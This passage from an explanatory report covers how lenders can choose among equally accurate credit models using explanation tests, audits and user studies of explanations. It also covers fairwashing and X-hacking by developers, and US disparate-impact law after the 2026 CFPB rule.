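*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) uses a set of equally accurate models to test explanations. Metamorphic testing is a way to check software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester states how outputs should relate to each other and counts how often they fail to.

The team trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine. It then explained these models' predictions for 50 test cases, altered the inputs, and counted how often each of five expected relations failed.

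| Expected relation | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top input moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top input, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top inputs, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
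| Inputs with almost no importance have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two inputs are in proportion to their importance | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation matters most for choosing a model. It requires two things, so if each independently had a 50% chance of holding, the relation would fail 75% of the time. The actual failure rates are close to that. Spieker and colleagues suggest that when equally accurate models have different explanations, the explanation method is often the cause, not the models.

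That may be too pessimistic about SHAP. The test adds a fixed amount to an input, but SHAP measures a different change. For the applicant with nearly average income, SHAP correctly ranked the postcode score first, although model m is four times as sensitive to income. That explanation would still fail the first relation. The team says a failure is a reason to look further and does not prove that an explanation is wrong. The altered cases may also be unrealistic. The SHAP explanations of two models had different top inputs in only 10% to 12% of comparisons.

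Before a lender chooses between two equally accurate models because their top inputs differ, it should alter those inputs in both models and compare how much accuracy each loses. Model B's reliance on the application channel passes this test, because shuffling the channel lowered B's accuracy far more than C's.

LIME ranked the same input first for all 27 wine models in nearly every test case. This may mean that one input dominates, or that LIME misses real differences between the models. If it misses them, it's of little use for choosing among equally accurate models, even if each explanation looks plausible.

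### Choosing a model for its flattering explanation

A developer can mislead people even with an explanation that is true to its model, by searching the equally accurate models for one whose explanation looks good and not mentioning the rest. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with a significant result.

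They tested how easily it could happen on 23 public datasets. For each one, they trained a standard random forest and used SHAP to identify its most important input. They then let an automated tool train other models for an hour and looked at those that were more accurate than the forest. In about a third of the datasets, the input stayed among the top three in all of these models. In about another third, almost every more accurate model had a different top three. When they deliberately searched for a model that ranked the input lower, they found one within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, usually in less than six minutes.

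Some of these changes are harmless. If an input ranks low in almost every better model, the random forest was probably the exception. The team also calculated SHAP values from only 100 test cases, so sampling error could have changed some close rankings.

The risk depends on how much information the inputs share, because a model can shift weight between overlapping inputs. Sharma and colleagues conclude that if all inputs were independent, nobody could change the SHAP values without changing the accuracy. In a longer search of the top four inputs in each dataset, they found no suitable model for 20 of the 92 inputs.

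Choosing a model partly by its explanation can be honest. The lender has good reason to favour C for not using postcodes, because C is the model it will deploy. But a lender that searches for a flattering explanation may judge models on the wrong point. If it had looked only for low reliance on postcodes, it might have chosen B, where postcodes contribute 0.01 to the gap, even though B's adverse impact ratio is only 0.72.

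Searching for a model that appears not to use postcodes can select one that the explanation method gets wrong. Suppose 100 equally accurate models all rely on postcodes, and the method has an independent 2% chance of missing this in each one. The chance that it misses this in at least one model is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A developer who searches all 100 will therefore probably find a model that appears not to use postcodes, even though it does. The developer should confirm the result with a separate test, such as altering the postcodes to see whether the model's predictions change.

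Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer look for this kind of selection by training many plausible models on the same data and plotting how much each relies on the input in question. If the reported model is at the extreme of the plot, the developer may have searched for it. This only justifies asking the developer about it, because a lender that searched openly for a fair model could also end up at the extreme. It would help distinguish the two cases if the developer had written a plan before the search, stating which models it would train and how it would choose among them.

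### Detecting a misleading explanation

*Fairwashing* means presenting an unfair model with an explanation that makes it look fair. The people a model refuses would struggle to detect this. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare them to a guest turned away from a club who cannot check the bouncer's reason. They prove that someone who can access a model only over a network cannot verify an explanation on its own. Comparing several explanations could reveal contradictions, but the paper shows that the chance of finding one is low in practice.

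An auditor with data on many applicants can do more. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), study companies that explain a complex model by providing a simple one that imitates it. Suppose a company used model A and offered a simple model that made the same decision as A for about 90% of applicants. (The figures for the simple model are invented.)

| | Reference group | Protected group |
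|---|---|---|
| Model A's approval rate | 60% | 42% |
| Simple model's approval rate | 52% | 52% |
| Share of A's approvals that the simple model also approves | 85% | 98% |
| Share of A's refusals that the simple model approves | 2.5% | 19% |

The simple model makes the company appear to treat both groups alike. The last two rows show that its errors make the reference group look worse off and the protected group look better off. The team's detector, FRAUD-Detect, combines the differences in these rates into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. It needs only both models' decisions and each person's group.

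The detector must allow for an imperfect match, because an honest explanation can also understate unfairness. If a simple model approved 90% of A's approvals and 10% of A's refusals in both groups, its approval rates would be 58% and 43.6%, a gap of 14.4 points instead of A's 18. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that when the original model is unfair, some understatement remains even if the simple model is equally accurate for both groups.

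The threshold therefore has to allow for honest errors, but a loose threshold also lets dishonest explanations through. One of the team's COMPAS models had a gap of 21.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, a company could have presented an explanation that showed no gap without being detected. With a threshold of 0.1, the explanation had to show a gap of at least 10.7 points to go undetected.

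An auditor who has the decisions and group memberships can also calculate A's approval rates directly, so FRAUD-Detect is useful mainly for checking whether the company's account of A is misleading.

Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that explanations produced after training can never certify that a model reasons fairly. Fair reasoning, they say, depends on what would happen if a person's group were different, which nobody can infer from observed data without assumptions about causes. This argument is convincing for proxies, and a lender faces the same difficulty when applying counterfactual fairness. It is less convincing for direct use of a protected feature, which an auditor can check by submitting records with that feature changed.

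### Access for auditors

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim in question.

| Claim | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The model approves both groups at similar rates | Decisions and group membership |
| The inputs named in an explanation predict the decisions | Decisions, applicants' records and the explanations |
| The model doesn't depend on a certain input | Permission to submit altered records |
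| The model in use is the one the auditor examined | A copy of the model and a sample of later decisions |

Auditors can easily overlook the last claim. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could worsen a model after an audit if it kept only the decisions the auditor had checked. Let N be the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap, meaning refusals in the favoured group and approvals in the other. If the auditor checks B decisions and the larger group has s members, the company can still widen the gap by at least

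(N − B)/s

For model A, N is 3,200 refusals in the reference group plus 840 approvals in the protected group, or 4,040. Even if the auditor picked the best 1,000 cases to check, the company could widen the gap by 3,040/8,000, or 38 percentage points.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that the company can change any unchecked decision. In experiments with logistic regressions and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases than the formula gives. Larger audits reduced the increases further but did not eliminate them. A simpler remedy is for the auditor to keep a copy of the model, run later applications through it and compare the decisions.

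People disagree about whether an auditor also needs to see inside the model, because companies want to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and the auditor's size. In one task, the auditors estimated the gap between two groups in the average predictions of 1,650 small classifiers. On this task, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals.

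Another task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most. The audited classifiers were small, and other auditing methods might do better with less access, so the results don't establish the minimum access a real audit needs. They suggest that a lender could let an auditor measure its approval rates without revealing how its model works, but an auditor who suspects false answers has good reason to ask for more access.

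## How well people choose models from explanations

A faithful explanation can still lead to a bad choice if the reviewer misreads it or doesn't act on it. The lender's staff will have to use explanations to choose among several tied models. Researchers have tested how well people do this, with mixed results.

### The first selection experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME partly for this purpose and tested it in three experiments. The first used simulated users and models that classified reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. The team added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so it helped predict the class. In the test data it appeared in 10% of both classes and no longer helped. The team trained pairs of random forests until the two had validation accuracy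 within 0.1% of each other but test accuracy at least 5% apart. Because there were only 320 validation reviews, the 0.1% limit meant both forests had to classify exactly the same number correctly.

A program simulated a person choosing between two forests. It took explanations of a few validation reviews, marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, it picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the other explanation methods. The choice of reviews to explain also mattered. The selection procedure adds one review at a time, always the one whose explanation covers the most important features not yet shown. This helped most when the program was given only a few explanations.

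So the explanations contained enough information to choose between the equally accurate models. But the program could identify an artificial feature immediately, while a person would have had to work out which features to distrust.

In the second experiment, crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning chose between two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. One was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". The team had trained the other after removing many such words from the data. To see which would do better in real use, the team tested both on 819 web pages about each subject.

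| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six posts, with at most six words in each explanation. The experiment had four versions with 100 workers each. Workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and the selection procedure. This is a stronger result than choosing correctly between equally accurate classifiers, because the wrong classifier was 5.4 points more accurate on held-out posts. However, every worker saw some explanation, so we can't tell how many would have chosen correctly from the posts and predictions alone.

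In the third experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course judged a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. The team had trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations, including a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 said it might be using snow or the background. After they saw which parts of each image had driven the predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

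The students judged only this one bad model, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would also have lowered their trust in a good one. They also answered the same questions about the same photographs twice, and a second look might have helped some of them even without explanations.

The flaws in all three experiments were easy to recognise. Each appeared as a single word or patch of an image, and nobody needs training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. When the team asked other crowd workers to mark irrelevant words for deletion, at least half of them agreed on 174 of about 200 words. A lender's reviewers would probably agree much less about a postcode, which may be a proxy for race, a fair measure of risk, or both.

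### Flaws that reviewers miss or tolerate

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) also asked people to choose between two models. Both were supposed to detect trains and buses in photographs, but the team had trained one on cars, vans and trucks, as if by mistake. Participants with some machine learning experience studied 32 photographs with both models' predictions, then answered 15 questions about which model they would deploy or which was more likely to be right about a given photograph.

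Without explanations, participants answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. With heatmaps from two standard methods, they answered between 48.9% and 80.0% correctly, depending on the method and on whether they could still see heatmaps while answering. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The team also drew artificial heatmaps that revealed the answer through simple highlighting rules. Participants who could see these while answering were right 75.6% of the time, which was also not a significant improvement.

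The study had only 42 usable participants in seven groups. A difference had to be about 19 percentage points to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. More tellingly, people shown the giveaway heatmaps still got a quarter of the answers wrong. Five of those 12 noticed that one model mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with one of the six people who saw no explanations, but noticing this did not clearly improve their choices.

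An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), found a similar gap between noticing a flaw and acting on it. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw one model at a time, with its predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it for sale. When a model relied on the background, most participants said the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the kind of heatmap, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Some participants still recommended the flawed model.

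Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. A reviewer choosing among equally accurate models can't rely on this clue.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a much larger randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, using the patients' records and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed when they also saw a model's predictions.

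| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have undone more than half of the harm or none of it. The clinicians' task was to diagnose patients, so the study doesn't directly show whether they would have rejected the biased models if asked.

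### Explanations that name a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it matters if an explanation names the protected feature itself. In the study, 350 people predicted which loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, which the model used. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised women's colleges. The explanations were bar charts showing how much each input changed the prediction.

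Each participant first judged ten applicants. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Participants who saw explanations that named gender rated the model as less fair than participants who saw no explanations did. Explanations that named only the university did not significantly change the ratings.

In both versions, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women, perhaps because some took the model's bias for information about the applicants' colleges. One participant wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

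The team then told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. In the university version, people who learned both facts recognised the unfairness more often. Those who also had explanations accepted more women than before. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had seen no explanations and had not yet learned about the bias, so the extra information seems mostly to have undone the harm from the explanations.

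Like the participants who saw only universities, the lender's reviewers will see "postcode" and "application channel" but not race. They need to know how each input is associated with the protected group, which an explanation of the model's predictions does not show.

More detail can also make an unfair model look better. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everybody would pass. All 83 participants saw the same eight predictions. One group saw only these, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw the statistics plus charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was correct but didn't reveal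 the model's rule.

The group with the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, that group still followed it in 89.3% of cases, compared with 75.3% in the others. Participants with the least detail reported problems with race or gender most often, but only 12 of the 28 did, and no participant fully worked out the rule. The team had deliberately left out feature importance, which would have pointed to race and gender. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding irrelevant facts to an explanation, but it does not show that a list of inputs would fail.

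### Reasons for the different results

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) divides studies into those where people judge one model and those where they compare two. The studies also differ in how visible the flaw was and what reviewers knew about it.

| Study | Flaw visible in one familiar input? | Reviewers told what to look for? | Task | Result with explanations |
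|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers | Yes, irrelevant words | No | Compare two models | Good choices, but no group without explanations |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, students | Yes, snow | No | Judge one model | Trust fell from 10 to 3 of 27 |
| Im and colleagues | Partly, cars | No | Compare two models | No significant gain |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Yes, background | No | Judge one model | Doubt, but no clear rejection |
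| Jabbour and colleagues | No, signs of age in bones | No | Diagnose patients | No significant gain |
| Goyal and colleagues, gender | Yes | Only later | Predict repayment | Better recognition, less fair decisions |
| Goyal and colleagues, university | No, a proxy | Only later | Predict repayment | No better recognition at first, less fair decisions |

The evidence that a flaw's visibility matters is fairly good, because Goyal and colleagues varied it while keeping the task the same. But a visible flaw isn't always enough, since the quality testers saw the background highlighted and still hesitated.

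Evidence also suggests that telling reviewers what to look for helps. In the 2022 study of unknown shortcuts by Adebayo's team, the only group that clearly rejected the flawed model had received a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a similar benefit from warnings in a simulated medical task. But a general warning may be too vague to help people spot a proxy. In the university version of the loan study, people without explanations recognised the unfairness more often only when they also learned which colleges were associated with women.

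The evidence that comparing models helps is weaker. None of these studies assigned some reviewers to compare models and others to judge the same models one at a time. The two studies that asked reviewers to compare models had different results, but they also used different flaws and kinds of explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students compared heatmaps from three networks side by side, but they chose the heatmap that was easiest to understand, which may not come from the best model.

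Comparing models is still worthwhile, because a reviewer who sees only model B may accept its use of the application channel as normal, without knowing that the equally accurate model C hardly needs it.

Reviewers may also read explanations carelessly or be too easily convinced by them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often did not read the explanations in detail. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's decisions, even wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people that a language model's answer was correct, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. A lender therefore can't tell whether its review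 works by asking staff if the explanations were helpful.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Even a careful reviewer can go wrong if the explanations describe the model less accurately for one group. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this using *fidelity*, which is how often a simple explanatory model makes the same prediction as the model it explains. As an invented example, suppose fidelity is 95% for the lender's reference group and 75% for its protected group, which makes up a fifth of applicants. Average fidelity is still 91%, even though the explanatory model's prediction differs from that of the lender's model for one in four protected applicants.

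The team tested four explanation methods on data about incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. The largest gaps in fidelity between groups occurred when LIME explained neural networks. On the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. On the law school data, fidelity for the racial group with the lowest score was 21.4 points below the average. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. Gaps were usually much smaller for logistic regressions, probably because LIME's linear explanations suit them better.

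SHAP had no gap when the explanation included every input, because its values always add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the team limited the number of inputs in the explanation. A lender that shows its reviewers only the top five SHAP values could therefore have the same problem.

The team also proved how such errors distort a fairness comparison. Let r₁ and r₀ be the average of the explanation's prediction minus the model's prediction in each of two groups. Then

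gap shown by the explanation − model's real gap = r₁ − r₀

For example, the simple model that made A look fair approved 8 points too few of the reference group and 10 points too many of the protected group, so r₁ − r₀ is −18 points. This cancels A's real gap of 18 points.

Explanations can be much less faithful for one group than for another without distorting the overall gap between the groups, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but average error differed by only 0.8 points. The explanations would have shown the overall gap between men and women almost correctly, but would have been much less reliable about individual decisions for one sex. Reviewers should therefore check fidelity by group if they read individual cases, and average errors by group if they compare approval rates.

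To estimate the effect on decisions, the team simulated an admissions officer who relied on a model and its explanations. Larger gaps in explanation fidelity between men and women led to larger gaps in the officer's accuracy. The simulation's assumptions about human behaviour came from a study of another task, so it shows that harm is plausible but not how large it would be.

Retraining the explanations to do better on difficult cases narrowed but did not eliminate LIME's gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. The lender should also measure fidelity on its own applicants instead of relying on published figures. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback to surgeons* found that one system's explanations were less reliable for a group of surgeons at one hospital, equally reliable at a second, and more reliable at a third.

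### Designing a review panel

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), 357 crowd workers preferred human decision makers to an arbitrarily chosen model or a random choice between models' outputs. But the experiments give little reason to think that people will settle ties between models well without help. The table lists steps that might help a panel and how far researchers have tested them.

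| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tell reviewers how each input is associated with the protected group | Tested | Improved recognition of a proxy in the loan study |
| Leave out details that don't bear on the choice | Tested | Extra detail increased agreement with an unfair model |
| Show candidates side by side | Partly tested | Worked for crowd workers, but nobody tested it against separate judgements |
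| State in advance what would disqualify a model | Inferred | Reviewers do better when they know what to look for |
| Include a model with a known flaw | Inferred | Researchers use such models to test people, but have not tested them as part of a real review |
| Record choices before discussion | Inferred | Keeps the reviewers' judgements independent |

For the side-by-side comparison, the lender should hide the models' names and vary their order so that nobody favours a model because they built it. The students' comparison of heatmaps did the same for its individual ratings.

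A disqualifying rule should be specific enough that two reviewers would apply it the same way. For example, the lender could exclude any model in which an input without an understandable link to repayment contributes more than 0.02 to the gap in mean score. This would exclude A because of its postcodes and B because of its application channel, but not C. As with the tolerance, the lender has to set this threshold before it sees the figures.

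The model with a known flaw should be as accurate as the real candidates, so that the panel can't identify it from its predictions. Its flaw should also resemble the one the lender fears. If the panel is mainly worried about proxies for race, a model that openly uses race would be too easy to spot. The lender could instead train one that relies on the code of the applicant's nearest branch, which carries much the same information as a postcode. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which researchers gave physicians deliberately faulty explanations in ten cases without telling them.

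The panel should also review a model that the lender has good reason to think is sound. Otherwise, the lender can't distinguish reviewers who spot flaws from reviewers who reject every model. Each reviewer should write down a choice and the reason for it before the discussion. The reason matters because a reviewer can reject the flawed model without noticing the planted flaw. In the husky experiment, three evaluators independently read the students' answers and judged whether each student had identified the snow. The lender could check its reviewers' reasons the same way.

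Reviewers are more likely to catch a problem if they judge a model independently. If each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one will spot it 97% of the time, but a majority will spot it only half the time. If each reviewer also has a 20% chance of objecting to a sound model, at least one will object to it 67% of the time. The lender should therefore test each objection, as it did with its suspicion about B's application channel, rather than reject a model because of a single objection or wait for a majority before taking one seriously.

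## Legal duties and the record of the decision

The lender's tests support choosing model C, but the lender still needs to know whether the law would have let it deploy model A, and whether it may prefer C because C approves more people from the protected group. US law on both points has been in dispute since a federal agency rewrote its main credit discrimination rule in 2026.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

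US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected feature. A lender does this if it scores men and women by different rules, or if it chooses an input in order to exclude a protected group. *Disparate impact* occurs when a policy that applies equally to everyone disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if the disadvantage is unintended.

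The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. For almost fifty years Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, recognised both kinds of discrimination. A disparate impact claim has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a policy disadvantages a protected group disproportionately.
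2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

Suppose a refused applicant sued over model A. A's adverse impact ratio of 0.70 would probably be enough for the first step, and the lender could cite A's accuracy for the second. The lender would then have trouble with the third, because C is as accurate as A and has a ratio of 0.85.

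The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes Regulation B for most lenders, describes the old wording in the rule that removed it, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under that wording, a practice with a disparate effect was lawful only if less disparate means could not reasonably meet the business need "as well". This test fits tied models closely. A fairer model that loses a lot of accuracy might not meet the need as well, but a lender that set a tolerance in advance has already stated how much accuracy it can give up.

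### The argument for a duty to search

In most disparate impact cases, the person suing has to find a less discriminatory alternative to the policy. That is very hard when the policy is a lender's model, because only the lender has the data and the means to train another one. The lender also has good reason to expect that a fairer model exists, since equally accurate models can differ widely in fairness. In 2024 Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues therefore argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before they deploy one.

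The argument has force because the three-step test can otherwise reward lenders for not looking for alternatives. A lender that trains A, B and C and deploys A creates a record of a better alternative that can be used against it, whereas a lender that trains only A has no such record.

One objection to the duty is its cost. Large lenders already train many candidate models, so measuring each one's approval rates adds little expense. A small credit union that buys its scores from a vendor can't retrain the model, so the duty would make more sense if it fell on the vendor. Searching can also reduce accuracy, as it did in FinRegLab's study, but the lender's tolerance limits the loss.

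It is harder to say how far the search must go. No lender can train every possible model, so somebody can always claim that one more attempt would have found a fairer one. A simple calculation helps. If a lender draws candidates independently from one training recipe, the chance that the next one will measure fairer than all n so far is

1/(n + 1)

After 50 candidates this is about 2%, and after 200 it is about 0.5%. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* develops a more careful stopping rule, which puts an upper limit on the likely gain from further searching so that a developer can show a court that it searched enough. Such results apply only to the training recipe the lender sampled from. A different kind of search, such as training with a fairness constraint, might still find a much better model.

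With hindsight about who repaid, an expert can build a model that is accurate and fair for exactly those applicants and useless for anyone else. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* argues that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative therefore won't work, and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. At the least, a court should want the proposed alternative tested on applicants whose data weren't used to find it.

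### The CFPB's 2026 rule

The CFPB published its new rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The rule deleted the passage on disparate impact from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for such claims. The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. The agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), an article by the law firm Venable.

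The CFPB bases its reading of ECOA mainly on the Act's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, largely because that Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on grounds such as race. Those words refer to an action's effects, not only the person's intent. ECOA only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" protected features, and the CFPB reads that phrase as not covering effects.

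The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on committee reports from Congress. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact. The CFPB replies that committee reports can't supply what the text of a law leaves out.

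The agency also has policy reasons. It worries that lenders who fear liability will consider race and sex when they design their policies, or will avoid new methods whose effects they can't predict. It says disparate impact liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit. It also thinks pressure to balance outcomes between races may violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

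The argument from the text is serious but has a weak point. Another section of the Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in property transactions "because of race" and doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court read it to cover disparate impact too. The CFPB answers that neighbouring provisions, including an exemption for property appraisers, make sense only on that reading, and that ECOA has nothing similar. Its critics point out that under ECOA, courts setting punitive damages consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks this may refer to degrees of intention. Both readings are possible, so it is hard to accept that the text is too plain to need other evidence.

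Under the new rule, a lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies a neutral input as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour people because of a protected feature. A chart showing that A relies on postcodes is evidence of how A works, but it doesn't show why the lender chose A. If the lender knew that postcodes drove much of A's gap, had C available at the same accuracy and deployed A anyway, a court might begin to suspect intent. Even an industry group that supported the rule told the CFPB that some evidence of disparate impact could be relevant in a disparate treatment case.

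### The lawsuits

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the rule. The first suit, filed in Washington on 27 May 2026, is the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Its plaintiffs argue that the *Griggs* opinion used the phrase "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it extended ECOA. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. They also object to the procedure, including a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving, and argue that the CFPB's acting director has no lawful authority to issue rules.

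Two of the plaintiffs are companies that test lending models, and one of them, SolasAI, took part in FinRegLab's study. According to the complaint, they have lost work because lenders are cutting back their fair lending analysis. They have an interest in saying so, since they must show harm to sue, but if they are right, the rule is already reducing the number of lenders that look for alternatives.

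The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), an article by lawyers who advise lenders, predicts that lower courts would allow disparate impact claims under ECOA but that the Supreme Court might not. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the judge has scheduled the two sides to file arguments from 29 September into December 2026, so a decision is unlikely before 2027.

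The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. It also challenges two other parts of the rule, which narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restrict lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

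Until a court decides, the lender can rely on the rule within limits. ECOA protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. But courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, so an applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the CFPB's reading. The good-faith defence also does not cover claims under other laws.

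### Housing loans and state law

A lender that makes home loans also has to comply with the Fair Housing Act. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the CFPB's rule does not change disparate impact liability under that Act or under state law. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision still stands, and an agency can't overrule it.

Many states have their own discrimination laws. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, published joint guidance on these laws (Massachusetts Attorney General, *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*). They say their laws forbid practices that discriminate in intent or effect, and they specifically mention loans. Their description of disparate impact includes practices that exclude people unnecessarily "even when more inclusive or less harmful options are available". Model C is such an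 option for a lender considering model A.

The details differ from state to state, and the attorneys general acknowledge that the guidance creates no new duties, but it shows what they are prepared to enforce. A nationwide lender would have to run one model in these states and another elsewhere to benefit fully from the federal change. Most lenders will probably find it easier to keep testing for disparate impact everywhere.

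### Using protected data to choose a model

To compare approval rates, the lender has to know or estimate which applicants belong to the protected group. Critics of a duty to search say that choosing a model on this basis is itself unequal treatment. The CFPB takes a similar view of the pressure that disparate impact liability puts on lenders, and quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that such liability puts a "racial thumb on the scales".

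Scalia made the remark in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case that gives some support to both sides. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. The Court held that this was unlawful discrimination against those who had passed. But the majority also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

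Comparing A, B and C before using any of them on a real application is closer to designing a test than to discarding its results. None of the models uses the protected feature, and C applies the same rule to everyone. Nobody has a claim to the decision A would have made. This seems a good answer, although *Ricci* concerned employment, and courts have not settled how far it applies to credit models.

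Other uses of protected data are riskier. A lender that gave each group its own cut-off would treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group. Training a model with a penalty for disparity carries a risk somewhere in between, because the finished model need not use race as an input, but data on race influenced its weights during training.

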